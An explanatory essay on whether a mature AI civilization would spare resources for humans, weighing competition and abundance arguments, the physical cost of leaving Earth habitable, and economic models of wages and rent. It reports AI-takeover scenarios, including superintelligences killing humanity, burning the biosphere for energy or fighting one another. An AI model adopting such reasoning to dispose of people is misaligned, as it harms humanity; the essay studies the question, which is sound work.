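# Whether a technologically mature AI civilization would have resources to spare for humans

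## Two views of a mature AI civilization

Whether an advanced AI civilization would have resources to spare for humans is a question about the very long run. Technology cannot improve forever, because physics limits how much work a joule of energy can do and how much computing a gram of matter can support. If AI systems come to run most of the economy and develop nearly everything those limits allow, growth will slow, and whoever controls the systems will hold a stock of matter and energy that new technology cannot enlarge.

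Writers disagree about what would happen to humans once an AI civilization is technologically mature. Some expect rivals to compete for resources until none remain for any other purpose (the competition view). Others expect a civilization so rich that keeping humans alive and well would take almost none of its resources (the abundance view). The dispute goes back to Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to outrun the food supply, so that new wealth ends up feeding more people instead of feeding people better.

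### Terms

A civilization reaches *technological maturity* when it has nearly all the productive and protective capabilities that physics permits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as a level of economic productivity and control over nature "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". Sewing needles reached a similar limit long ago, so a better needle is unlikely to change how much cloth a tailor can sew.

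A civilization's *surplus* is its total output minus what it needs to maintain the agents and equipment that produce it. A farm that harvests 100 sacks of grain and uses 70 for seed, fodder and the farmhands' bread has a surplus of 30. An individual agent's *margin* is what it takes in minus what it must use to keep existing. A shop with £1,000 in sales and £990 in costs each week has a weekly margin of £10.

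Most of the dispute depends on *slack*, which is harder to define. Slack means resources that an agent can spend on things that do not help it survive or compete, without a rival displacing it for doing so. A healthy profit margin does not prove that a business has slack. For example, the only café in a village can close on Sundays and still be open a year later, but a café with the same weekly takings and costs on a street with ten others perhaps cannot.

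In *zero-sum competition*, one party gains only what another loses, as when two children divide the last slice of cake. In a *Malthusian equilibrium*, population has grown until the typical worker earns only enough to maintain and replace itself. Fish in a garden pond can reach this state by breeding until there is just enough food to keep their number steady.

### The competition view

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

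1. Technology and territory both have limits, so at some point total output stops growing.
2. Anyone with hardware and energy can copy an AI, quickly and in any number, so the AI population expands until resources run short.
3. From then on, an agent can gain resources only by taking them from a rival.
4. An agent that spends on anything besides keeping and taking resources falls behind agents that do not, and in time they displace it.
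5. Feeding and housing humans is spending of that sort, so in the long run no surviving agent does it.

The economist Robin Hanson supported step 1 with a calculation in *This is the Dream Time* (2009). Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years. Our galaxy contains about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to yield about 10²⁹³⁰ times today's entire income. The problem would arise much sooner, since income would already have grown by a factor of 10⁷⁰ after about 23,000 years.

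An end to growth would not by itself make anyone poor, but Hanson also assumes that people stay free to have as many children as they like. Rich countries have fewer children than they used to, but some groups within them still have many, and he expects such groups to outgrow the economy until income per head falls close to subsistence. On this view, present wealth is temporary. Hanson calls our era a "dreamtime", in which large buffers let people act on mistaken beliefs and unhelpful values and still live long lives. He thinks these distant descendants will be "basically happy", so life near subsistence need not be miserable. He also makes the forecast conditional, saying it holds "unless strong central controls prevent it". A reader who replied to the essay thought such controls likely, because whoever is in charge will restrict reproduction where it threatens them. The two agree that unrestricted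 reproduction would push incomes down, but disagree about how often someone will be able to restrict it.

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, reasoned from the same kind of group, the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect whose women bear nine children on average. The sect has kept growing although many members leave, because a couple with nine children adds to it as long as more than two of them stay. Bostrom concluded that events would eventually prove Malthus right if the human social and economic habitat stopped changing. He treats this as something only magic could bring about for present-day humans. A technologically mature civilization would come much closer to it, because the inventions that kept upsetting Malthus's forecast would have stopped.

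Births are slow, however, and the essayist Scott Alexander made the link to machines in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is the ancient god to whom parents sacrificed children in exchange for victory in war, and Alexander uses the name for competition that nobody wants but nobody can quit alone. In one of his examples, the first rats to reach an island have more food than they can eat and spend their time making art, but they breed until the island is full. A sect that gives up art to forage then loses slightly fewer members in each generation than the rest. Eventually no rat makes art, and any group that tries to revive it dies out.

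Alexander asks why human life has not already gone that way, and he names four restraints: spare resources, physical limits on how hard anyone can drive a worker, the need for firms to please customers and politicians to please voters, and people's ability to coordinate by making agreements they can enforce. He compares the present to a whale carcass on the sea floor, which feeds the first animals well until others arrive and multiply. He argues that technology weakens all four restraints, and that copying eliminates the spare resources. A human pregnancy takes nine months and the child needs years of care, whereas anyone with enough hardware can produce another AI almost at once.

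A copy of an AI starts out with the goals of the original, so copying also avoids a problem for human groups that try to grow by having many children, who may leave the group. Alexander discusses Quiverfull, a Christian movement that aims at very large families and hopes to become a majority through births alone. If each couple has eight children and four in five leave (the rate he quotes for very religious children), fewer than two remain to replace their parents, and the movement shrinks.

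Two replies to Alexander are relevant to step 4. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that he assumes wholly selfish behaviour, and that his conclusion weakens a good deal if people are only 95% selfish. *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) adds that scientists have cooperated to raise their statistical standards, that corrupt governments mostly hand out fairly small favours, and that states rarely seize most of the available wealth. These are fair objections to the view that competition quickly strips everything away. They apply less to a mature civilization, because the examples come from a growing economy, where Alexander himself says spare resources hold competition back. Step 4 also implies that the remaining 5% of unselfishness will disappear, so the first reply works only if selection against it is weak.

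Step 3 has a timing problem. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach of colonization, and predicts that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) will reach technological maturity much faster than it settles them. Invention would then end while nearly all the territory was still empty. An agent could keep gaining territory for a very long time without taking any a rival already held, although agents would still compete to claim empty territory, and that race may use a lot of resources.

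### The abundance view

The opposing argument is shorter.

1. At maturity, total wealth is enormous by any present standard.
2. Humans need very little of it.
3. For most goals, the last unit of resources adds much less than the first, so an agent that gives up a tiny share loses almost nothing it values.
4. An agent that cares about humans even faintly will therefore keep them alive and well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, opposes the conclusion but provides figures for the first two steps. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he estimates that Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky as seen from the Sun. A superintelligence that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would therefore lose less than half a billionth of its energy supply by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky is answering a claim he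 finds common among "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. They claim that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is big, which goes straight from steps 1 and 2 to the conclusion. The size of the solar system means that sparing Earth would take only a tiny share of the available resources, but it doesn't give a superintelligence a reason to do so.

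Step 3 is meant to help show why an agent would have a reason to share resources with humans. It does not hold for every goal, since an agent might value each further unit of resources as much as the first, but even that agent would lose only the tiny share it gave up. Agents that value expansion for its own sake are a harder case, because they lack the faint concern for humans that step 4 relies on.

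Bostrom used similar reasoning in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he suggested that a superintelligence could put almost the whole accessible universe to what it judged the best use and still set one galaxy aside for humans. Alexander replied that Moloch cannot agree even to this, just as rats filling an island do not keep back a corner for the artists. Each could be right about his own case, because they are describing different situations. Bostrom has in mind a single agent, which can choose to leave a galaxy alone. In the population under selection that Alexander describes, nobody chooses the outcome, and an agent that left a galaxy alone might lose it to one that did not.

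In the abundance view, the return of slack at maturity, after competition has removed it along the way, is an inference from steps 1 to 3. It also assumes that competition has ended, or has become too weak to put a generous agent at a disadvantage. None of these authors says that slack returns, and Hanson and Alexander predict the reverse. The claim that Yudkowsky reports is about the size of the solar system, not the end of growth, and Bostrom's spare galaxy is a proposal about what a superintelligence could spare. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes humans who keep a "tiny sliver" of the reachable universe, and treats this as giving away what could have been theirs.

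### Three questions

The two arguments conflict less than their conclusions do. Enormous total wealth is compatible with a Malthusian equilibrium, provided enough agents share it. An agent may also care about humans and still lose its resources to one that does not. Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "resources to spare", which runs together three questions:

1. Does a surplus exist?
2. Who holds it?
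3. Can the holder spend some of it on humans without losing its position?

A surplus can exist even where the typical worker has nothing left over. In a Malthusian equilibrium, a worker's income only just covers its upkeep, but land, energy and matter are still scarce, and their owners collect *rent*, the income from owning something that competitors cannot make more of. A lord can have a full barn while the peasants in his village live at subsistence. Hanson's forecast is about income per head, so even if it is correct, the owners could have a little or a lot. If humans still own some of the land or energy, their upkeep depends on keeping that property rather than on anyone's goodwill.

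An AI with surplus resources may still not be free to give them away. If its rivals put all of their surplus into military power, it must do the same or lose its territory. The competition view is mainly a claim about this pressure. How well it applies to aid for humans depends on how much the aid would handicap the AI. An AI that gives up half a billionth of its income may take a very long time to fall behind, if it falls behind at all.

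All three questions concern the ability to give, but even a large surplus does nothing for humans who own no part of it unless some of its holders also wish to give. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. The share of the Sun's output that Earth needs corresponds to $77.18 of a $170 billion fortune. Arnault has a surplus, holds it himself, and could part with $77 at no risk to his position, yet he does not send it to a stranger who asks. The comparison shows that being able to afford a gift does not make someone want to give it. It does not show that the wish is rare (some billionaires give a great deal away), and step 4 of the abundance view concerns only agents that have the wish to some degree.

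The AI's wish also has to be of a suitable kind. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes some unsuitable ones. An AI might grant any human wish within a small budget of energy and matter, with no safeguards, until somebody wishes for the destruction of humanity. It might keep people apart to stop them killing one another, then let all but the most cautious ruin their minds with careless wishes. It might build a small habitable world and satisfy its inhabitants' spite along with their love. All of these would take few resources and express some slight concern for what humans want. Slight concern may therefore be enough to keep humans alive, but step 4 does not show that they would be "alive and well".

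A *singleton*, meaning a single decision-making authority able to prevent competition at the highest level, would have no rival that could displace it. Alexander hopes for a superintelligent singleton that shares human values and is far enough ahead of everyone else to suppress competition permanently. Human monarchs are a poor guide to how a singleton would behave, because they have to keep generals and officials loyal, though a singleton with internal factions might be similarly constrained. Even a perfectly secure singleton would spend its resources on whatever it wanted. For example, Alexander also describes a superintelligence that faces no competition and turns everything within reach into paperclips.

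## Physical calculations: where growth ends and what sparing humans costs

The competition view is right only if growth ends, and the abundance view only if human upkeep is a tiny part of a mature economy. Fairly simple arithmetic can check both claims, although the resources upkeep requires depend a good deal on what form it takes and when someone has to provide it.

### Where growth ends

Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, considers a world economy that keeps doubling about every 15 years, as it has recently. In ten thousand years it would double about 667 times, growing by a factor of about 10²⁰⁰. Hanson starts from roughly ten billion people, so the final economy would equal that of 10²¹⁰ people living as we do now. Each of the galaxy's 10⁷⁰ atoms would therefore have to support 10¹⁴⁰ people.

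The alternative is fewer people who are much richer, and Hanson uses a gamble to show how rich they would have to be. In his example, a person lives at subsistence, and their satisfaction rises with the square root of income, so quadrupling their income doubles their satisfaction. They can either accept a guaranteed move to today's average income, about twenty times subsistence, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and receive 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence only if every die shows a 1. Under the square-root formula, the gamble has the higher expected satisfaction. Hanson doubts that any experience could be good enough to justify taking it for creatures like us.

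In Econlib's *robins atoms* (2009), the economist Bryan Caplan questioned Hanson's argument by imagining a universe containing one person and an excellent virtual reality machine, inside which that person is a god. He asked why we shouldn't call this person's standard of living infinitely higher than ours. Hanson answered with the same test, asking whether anyone would give up half their income for an arbitrarily small chance of using the machine. Even if Caplan is right about value, each person's machine would need hardware and energy. Satisfaction might keep growing for longer than Hanson allows, but that growth wouldn't create more matter to share.

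*Limits To Growth* concludes that, within a million years, economic growth must fall below the rate at which a population could grow if nothing held it back. If the economy grew by 0.01% a year and the population could grow by 1%, income per head would fall unless something held births down. Population growth must also stop eventually, because at 1% a year, ten billion people would outnumber the atoms in the galaxy in about 14,000 years.

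Energy would limit growth much sooner than the supply of atoms would. Magnus Vinding's *The future of growth* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017) cites an estimate by the physicist Tom Murphy. Murphy assumed that energy use grows by 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century, which is slower than its average growth in the United States over the past 350 years or so. Solar panels would then have to cover all of Earth's land in under 350 years, and the oceans as well in 400. Humanity would need the Sun's entire output after 1,350 years and that of every star in the galaxy after 2,500. Growth would slow well before that last point, because the galaxy is 100,000 light years across and most of its stars would be too far away to reach in time. Fusion wouldn't remove the limit, since any power source that kept up with this growth would have to outshine the Sun within 1,400 years.

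Computing has similar limits. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 10⁵¹ operations a second, compared with 10¹⁰ for the computers of his day. If performance doubled every two years, it would reach that limit in about 250 years. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman allowed for colonization at the speed of light and still found that the doubling must stop within 600 years.

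Faster growth would reach these limits sooner. Hanson has suggested that the economy may one day double every couple of weeks. If it doubled every 15 days, it would grow as much in less than 30 years as it would in 10,000 years at today's pace. That much growth could not happen so quickly, because nobody can reach anything more than 30 light years away in 30 years.

Territory takes longest to run out. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated that self-copying probes launched now could reach about 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80% and 4.1 billion at 99%. The number is limited because the universe's expansion is accelerating, so distant galaxies eventually recede too quickly for any probe to catch.

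*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic, 2017) points out that the expansion of the universe will eventually separate clusters of galaxies for good, so a civilization that spreads across several clusters will break into parts that cannot communicate. The paper also notes that the energy a computation needs is proportional to temperature, so a patient civilization could get more computing out of the same fuel by waiting for the universe to cool. Computing could therefore keep growing after the energy supply stopped growing, but only by drawing on a fixed stock of fuel.

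### What it costs to leave Earth alone

Sunlight spreads out in every direction, so by the time it reaches Earth's distance it covers a sphere of area 4πd², where d is 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. Earth intercepts a disc of area πr², where r is 6.4 × 10⁶ metres. Earth's share is the disc divided by the sphere:

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. Since the Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts.

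This share is the minimum an AI civilization would give up by leaving a gap in its solar collectors, and the actual loss could be a good deal higher. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* treats the share as the full loss.

One reason is that the Sun is over 100 times as wide as Earth, so a gap close to the Sun has to be much wider than Earth for the whole solar disc to shine on us. For collectors at Mercury's distance, the gap would take up about 14 millionths of the shell, which is 30,000 times the share of sunlight that Earth receives. Most of the light passing through it would miss Earth. A second set of collectors further out could catch most of that light, but without them the loss would be much larger than Yudkowsky's figure implies.

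Waste heat is a more serious problem. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, which they must radiate into space. According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), a shell of structures at about Earth's distance from the Sun would glow in the infrared like an object at a few hundred kelvin. Earth would receive that infrared in addition to its sunlight. In *Kardashev’s Curse*, Shaikh reports the physicist Ian Marius Peters's calculation that a complete swarm of collectors near Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140°C and vaporize the oceans.

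In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) looked for a design that would leave Earth habitable, and found that a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun could collect 4% of the Sun's power while warming Earth by less than 3°C. If nobody could do better, keeping Earth habitable would mean giving up 96% of the Sun's power rather than half a billionth of it. But Peters studied silicon panels, and his 4% also reflects how much material the solar system contains. A technologically mature civilization could refrigerate the planet. With mirrors to keep out the sphere's thermal radiation, an ideal heat pump would need roughly half as much power as the heat it removed. Even at a tenth of the ideal efficiency, sunlight and cooling together would take only about two billionths of the Sun's output.

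Sparing Earth also leaves its matter unused. Earth contains about half of the rock and metal in the four inner planets, and about 0.2% of the mass of all the planets. The solar collectors don't require it, since Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that half of Mercury would be enough to surround the Sun with reflectors averaging half a millimetre thick. A civilization that wanted rock for other purposes would lose far more by giving up Earth's matter than by giving up the sunlight that reaches it, at least until it could mine other solar systems.

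In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares mentions that an AI could take the Sun apart instead of enclosing it. Leaving the Sun to shine on Earth would then mean giving up a whole star, which is nearly everything in the solar system but only one of the 250 billion stars in the Milky Way.

Finally, keeping Earth livable would slow the AI down, because building as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Soares, guesses that the delay would be about a month rather than a year. A probe launched now at 99% of light speed could reach galaxies up to about 13 billion light years away, and that limit shrinks by about one light year for each year of delay. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so each year of delay loses about three parts in 13 billion of the reachable volume, or roughly one galaxy.

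Losing a galaxy would be a far greater loss than giving up Earth's sunlight. Soares has this kind of loss in mind when he suggests that an AI might burn the biosphere for a small gain in speed. But with a month's delay, the AI would lose only about two parts in 100 billion of everything it could reach.

### Cheaper ways to spare humans

An AI could keep humans alive without keeping Earth as it is. Planets house people inefficiently because almost all their mass lies far below the surface and does little except provide gravity. A rotating habitat needs only a thin hull to imitate gravity. *Making Habitable Worlds* (2023) describes the physicist Freeman Dyson's proposal to spread Jupiter's mass into a two-to-three-metre-thick shell around the Sun, with about two tonnes per square metre. Dyson thought this would be enough for comfortable living space and all the machinery.

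If habitats of the same thickness gave each of 8 billion people a hectare, lit as brightly as the average hectare of Earth, they would need less than a millionth of Mercury's mass and about a sixth of the sunlight that Earth receives. The saving is mainly in matter. Using habitats would also let the AI put the humans somewhere cool and out of the way, which would avoid most of the waste heat problem.

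Yudkowsky estimates that a human body uses 100 watts, or 800 gigawatts for everyone. This counts only the energy in food. Crops capture perhaps 1% of the light that falls on them, so growing the food in fields would take about a hundred times as much energy. For comparison, *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) puts humanity's total energy use in 2019 at 4.81 × 10⁻¹² per cent of the Sun's output, or about 18 terawatts.

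Running humans as software would take even fewer resources. Armstrong and Sandberg take 100 terabytes as a reasonable estimate for recording the connections in one brain, and calculate that a gram of diamond could store about as many brains as there are people in Britain. At that density, everyone alive would fit into roughly 130 grams. Running the minds would also take energy. If each mind needed 10¹⁸ operations a second (a guess, and the true number may be very different), and each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the thermodynamic minimum for 8 billion minds would be about 23 megawatts.

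| Way of keeping 8 billion humans | Power needed | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Earth with all its sunlight | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Artificial habitats, one hectare each | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ W | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Energy in food alone | 8 × 10¹¹ W | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Software at the thermodynamic minimum | 2.3 × 10⁷ W | 6 × 10⁻²⁰ |

These options are not equally good for humans. Many people would not regard a running copy of their brain as their own survival, and some doubt that it would be conscious. An AI that cared about humans only slightly might still choose the software because it uses the fewest resources. Keeping Earth uses the most resources of any option in the table, but it is the only option that preserves forests, oceans and other animals as they are.

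Guarding the humans would add to the resources needed in each case. Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that taking them apart would be easier than watching them forever. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilization could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to below one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggests assigning several superintelligent guards to every person. If each person had ten guards using 100 watts each, the guards would need 8 terawatts in total, less than half of humanity's present energy use.

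All these figures assume that the human population stays near 8 billion. If it grew by 1% a year, their food energy alone would exceed the Sun's entire output in about 3,400 years. Hanson's argument about population therefore applies to the humans in the habitat as well as to the AIs outside it. A promise to support all descendants of the current population could eventually use up all the civilization's resources, whereas a promise to support a fixed number of people would use almost none.

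### How the price falls as industry grows

Every share in the table is a fraction of the Sun's whole output. An AI economy would begin with far less energy than that, and leaving Earth untouched would at first mean giving up nearly all of it.

While industry stays on Earth, humans and machines need the same land, light and cooling. The machines can cover the planet with solar panels, which take the light from plants, or they can use nuclear power and heat the air and sea. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) modelled Earth-like planets whose energy use keeps growing exponentially. At about 1% growth a year, such a planet becomes uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years, whatever the energy source. Over 1,000 years, that growth would multiply today's energy use by about 21,000, to more than twice the sunlight that falls on Earth.

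Suppose humans could live with extra heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, a little less than the heating effect of the greenhouse gases they have added so far. If industry were still confined to Earth and could otherwise produce as much heat as all the absorbed sunlight, it would have to give up 99% of its energy to spare humans.

Leaving Earth untouched takes a smaller share of an economy's energy once industry moves into space. If an economy collects a fraction f of the Sun's output, it gives up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ / f of its energy by sparing Earth. That share is about one part in 2,200 for an economy using a millionth of the Sun's output, one part in 22 million at 1%, and one part in 2.2 billion at 100%. An economy that used every star in the Milky Way would give up less than one part in 10²⁰.

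How long sparing humans would take a large share of resources depends on the speed of construction. At Murphy's tenfold growth per century, an economy would take about 950 years to go from using all of Earth's sunlight to using all of the Sun's. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a much faster route. Their scenario starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which supply the power to mine the planet, launch the material and make more collectors. Each round of processing takes five years, and the new collectors power the next round. Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four. They assume full automation but consider their other assumptions conservative.

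An AI's incentive to damage Earth is greatest during rapid industrial growth, long before it is rich enough to spare Earth while giving up almost nothing. Soares's suggestion about burning the biosphere shows why. He recalls, without having checked the number recently, that burning a square metre of living matter releases about ten times the energy that area receives from the Sun in a day. On that figure, burning the whole biosphere would yield about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in ten days. An AI short of power might find that useful, but the Sun emits that much energy in less than half a millisecond.

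### Price and motive

Christiano estimates that an AI would increase its resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion by killing humans. He doesn't give a derivation, but the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth falls within that range, as does the share of the reachable galaxies that would be lost to a month's delay. There is a strong physical case that sparing humans would take only a tiny share of a mature civilization's resources. Several of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and the share would still be small for a civilization that uses many stars.

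Calculations of energy and matter cannot settle whether an AI would choose to spare humans. Soares set out to discuss only AIs that place no value on humans, which would not give up even a small amount of resources for them. Christiano thinks such complete indifference is less likely than a slight preference about humans, for or against, and that even a slight preference would decide the outcome because so few resources are at stake. So Christiano and Soares mostly disagree about what AIs will want.

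Christiano is not especially reassured by his own estimate, and still thinks an AI takeover has roughly a 50% chance of killing billions of people. This figure is his judgment rather than a model's output, and he disagrees with both people who say 99% and people who say 1%. Another commenter gave a 50% chance that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people, but later lowered the estimate.

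Christiano's 50% estimate depends little on the resources saved by killing humans. He mentions weak AIs that kill people to win control, and AIs that dislike humans or want Earth in particular for a giant data centre. He considers a war between powerful AIs the most likely danger. The civilization as a whole loses almost nothing from a delay of a few days, because the galaxies will still be there, but the same delay could decide which of two competing AIs gets most of them.

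## Economic theory: what competition does to wages, profits and rents

AIs can compete without fighting, by underbidding one another for work. On the competition view, this would leave nothing to spare even in a civilization where everyone honours contracts. Economists have studied this kind of competition for two centuries. In their models, it can push wages down to the cost of upkeep, but a surplus usually remains and goes to the owners of resources that nobody can make more of.

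### Zero profit and zero surplus

When the bakeries in a town earn more than their owners could make elsewhere with the same money and effort, other people open bakeries. Bread gets cheaper, and people stop opening bakeries once a typical one earns no more than the alternatives. Economists call earnings above that level *economic profit*, and free entry drives it to zero. The bakers still make a living, because the pay they could get in another job counts as one of their costs.

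Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, apply the same reasoning to inventors. If enough people are equally able to innovate, the expected gain falls until it just covers the cost of trying, although a few of them will make fortunes and most will earn little. If only a few people have the skill, or if the first firm in a market can undercut later entrants, the gains stay above the cost.

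Location is different, because nobody can copy it. If a bakery beside the station takes £1,000 a week more than an identical one in a side street, any baker would like that site, so the landlord can charge almost £1,000 a week more in rent and still find a tenant. The baker then makes almost no economic profit, and the landlord collects the extra rent for as long as people use the station. A baker who owned the building would earn that money as its landlord.

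Zero profit therefore means only that a newcomer has nothing to gain by entering the market. Total output can still be far greater than what is needed to sustain everyone and maintain all the equipment.

### Workers that anyone can copy

David Ricardo relied on Malthus's law in his theory of how an economy divides its income. According to *Main Concepts and Principles of Political Economy* (2023), he treated long-run wages as fixed at the minimum needed for subsistence.

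*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the pre-industrial economy as Y = A·F(T, L), where Y is output, A is technology that hardly improves, T is land and L is labour. Each additional worker on the same land adds less output than the one before, so population growth eventually leads to a Malthusian equilibrium, in which land is the most valuable input. Industrialization made labour scarce, so wages rose as output grew 20-fold. AIs that could do any job would make labour plentiful again.

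In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines a contract lawyer who is an upload, or "em" in his later work: a computer model of a person's brain that behaves as the person would. She lets someone copy her if the copy can earn enough for a life she considers worth living. The copy already knows contract law, and it can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. Copying continues until wages for contract lawyers fall to about the lowest that any upload in the profession will accept. A few willing uploads are enough to cause this, even if most refuse to be copied on these terms. Many of the original lawyers lose their jobs, although the total number of lawyers rises, and a large fraction of the profession ends up being copies of the same person.

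Hanson's minimum is slightly above bare upkeep, because the lawyer has standards for what makes life worth living. An AI without such standards would accept less. He also allows for an exception, in which a family of copies that was expensive to train agrees to limit its numbers to keep its price up, much as a software company charges more than it costs to supply another download.

### A worked example

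A small model shows where the money goes. Let output be

100 × L^0.7 × T^0.3

where L is the number of workers and T is the quantity of land, fixed at 1. "Land" here means everything that nobody can make more of, including energy and matter. The workers are identical AIs, and each uses 10 units of output a year for maintenance. Employers compete for workers, so they pay each one what the last worker hired adds to output, which is 70 / L^0.3. The landowner keeps the rest as rent.

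| Workers | Output | Wage per worker | Total wages | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| 10 | 501 | 35.1 | 351 | 150 |
| 100 | 2,512 | 17.6 | 1,758 | 754 |
| 656 | 9,370 | 10 | 6,560 | 2,810 |

With 100 workers, a new copy earns 17.6 a year and costs 10 in upkeep, so somebody will make one. Copying stops when the wage falls to 10, at 7^(1/0.3), or about 656 workers. The economy then produces 9,370 a year and spends 6,560 on upkeep. The remaining 2,810 is all rent.

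This is also the largest surplus the land can produce. Each extra worker adds more than it costs until there are 656, and less than it costs after that. The landowner's income is therefore highest at the population that leaves workers with nothing to spare.

Korinek and Stiglitz prove a more general result about the transfer from workers to owners. If machines are perfect substitutes for human workers, adding one machine raises output by the machine's own wage. Existing workers also lose some income, and the owners of the other inputs gain exactly that amount. In the example, the 101st worker lowers everyone else's wage by about 0.05, so the other hundred lose about 5.3 in total and the rent rises by the same amount.

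The effect on wages depends on whether production needs an input that nobody can make more of. Korinek and Stiglitz find that the human wage may not fall at all if investors can build more of everything that labour works with, because the extra workers get extra equipment. If land or another natural resource is scarce, wages fall and the owners of that resource take all the gains.

Better technology raises wages only temporarily. If productivity doubles, from 100 to 200 in the formula, the wage of the 656 workers jumps to 20. Copying becomes worthwhile again and continues until about 6,610 workers earn 10 each. Output and rent both grow about tenfold, with rent reaching 28,300. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find a similar multiplier in a growth model with fixed land, where output grows at the rate of technological progress divided by land's share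 of income. With a 30% share, 1% progress a year produces 3.3% growth, while the wage stagnates. When progress stops at technological maturity, rent stops rising but stays at the level it has reached.

Cheaper upkeep is worse for any humans doing the same work. If the maintenance cost falls from 10 to 5 and productivity stays at its original level, there are again about 6,610 workers, and rent rises fivefold to about 14,200. The wage falls to 5, so a human who needs 10 to live can no longer survive on it. Korinek (2021) states the general rule that once a machine can replace a worker, the competitive wage is the cost of owning and running the machine, which may be less than a human needs.

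Owning the AIs does not provide much protection either. Once copying ends, each worker earns 10 and costs 10, so its owner makes only a normal return on the hardware. Hanson similarly told Gizmodo that slavery offers little profit if wages are near subsistence. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI that can perfectly replace labour and finds that adding more of it lowers the income from AI capital along with the wage.

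The worker AIs in this model have no slack, because one that gave away any of its income of 10 could not pay for its own maintenance. Any slack in the economy belongs to the resource owners.

### How large the owners' share would be

The 30% share in the example is an assumption, set by the exponent on T, and present-day figures are much lower. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, estimate that natural resources receive less than 5% of world income, with no clear trend since 1970. They count fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture, but not building land in cities.

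A smaller share for land does not necessarily mean less rent. If land matters less to production, each extra worker's output falls more slowly, so copying goes on for longer. With a 5% share and everything else unchanged, the example would end with about 4 × 10¹⁹ workers and rent vastly greater than 2,810. Each worker needs some energy and matter, so physical limits would stop the copying long before it reached that number, and land's share would probably rise as those limits got closer.

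How the share changes depends on how easily other inputs can replace natural resources. Eden and Kuruc use this formula:

share / (1 − share) = constant × (E / G)^ρ

E is the quantity of natural resources, and G is labour and capital combined. ρ is negative if resources are hard to replace and positive if they are easy to replace. When ρ is zero, resources' share never changes, as in the worked example. Suppose that share starts at 5%, and labour and capital grow a thousandfold while resources stay fixed. The share rises to about 62% if ρ is −0.5 and falls to about 0.2% if ρ is 0.5.

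Labour and capital have grown much faster than the use of natural resources since 1970, yet the resource share has stayed flat, which suggests that ρ is near zero. But Eden and Kuruc consider human populations of roughly the sizes seen so far, and a workforce that anyone can copy might be far larger. According to Trammell and Korinek, the fixed resource's share eventually approaches 100% if the resource is hard enough to replace. Close to the physical limits, that seems more likely than a flat share, because no invention lets a machine run without energy.

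Rents also depend on how much more people buy of the goods that AI makes cheaper. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy with one good that AI makes cheaply and another in fixed supply. If the price of software halves and people buy only slightly more of it, they spend less on software in total and can bid more for land. If they buy more than twice as much, they have less left for land, and its rent falls. The paper also finds that a fixed stock of computing hardware earns a rent only while there is a binding limit on how much computing it can deliver.

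### When owners cannot keep the rent

The 2,810 is slack only if the landowner is free to spend it on other things. If rivals force it to spend the whole rent on guards at 10 each, it hires 281 guards and has nothing left for humans. Estimating how much of their rent rivals would spend on arms requires a model of conflict.

Landowners might instead have to spend their rent on running more workers. Each worker beyond the 656th adds less to output than the 10 it needs for upkeep, so the landowner has to cover the difference. These subsidies use up all the rent at about 2,154 workers. The economy then produces 21,540, more than twice as much as it did with 656 workers, but all of it goes to upkeep and no surplus is left.

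The same thing happens if nobody owns the land and the workers divide the output equally. Newcomers compare their upkeep with the average output per worker instead of with the output they would add, so the population grows until the average falls to 10, again at 2,154 workers. This is probably the closest that ordinary economics comes to the competition view. It suggests that the surplus depends on having owners who can keep newcomers out, though those owners can be completely selfish.

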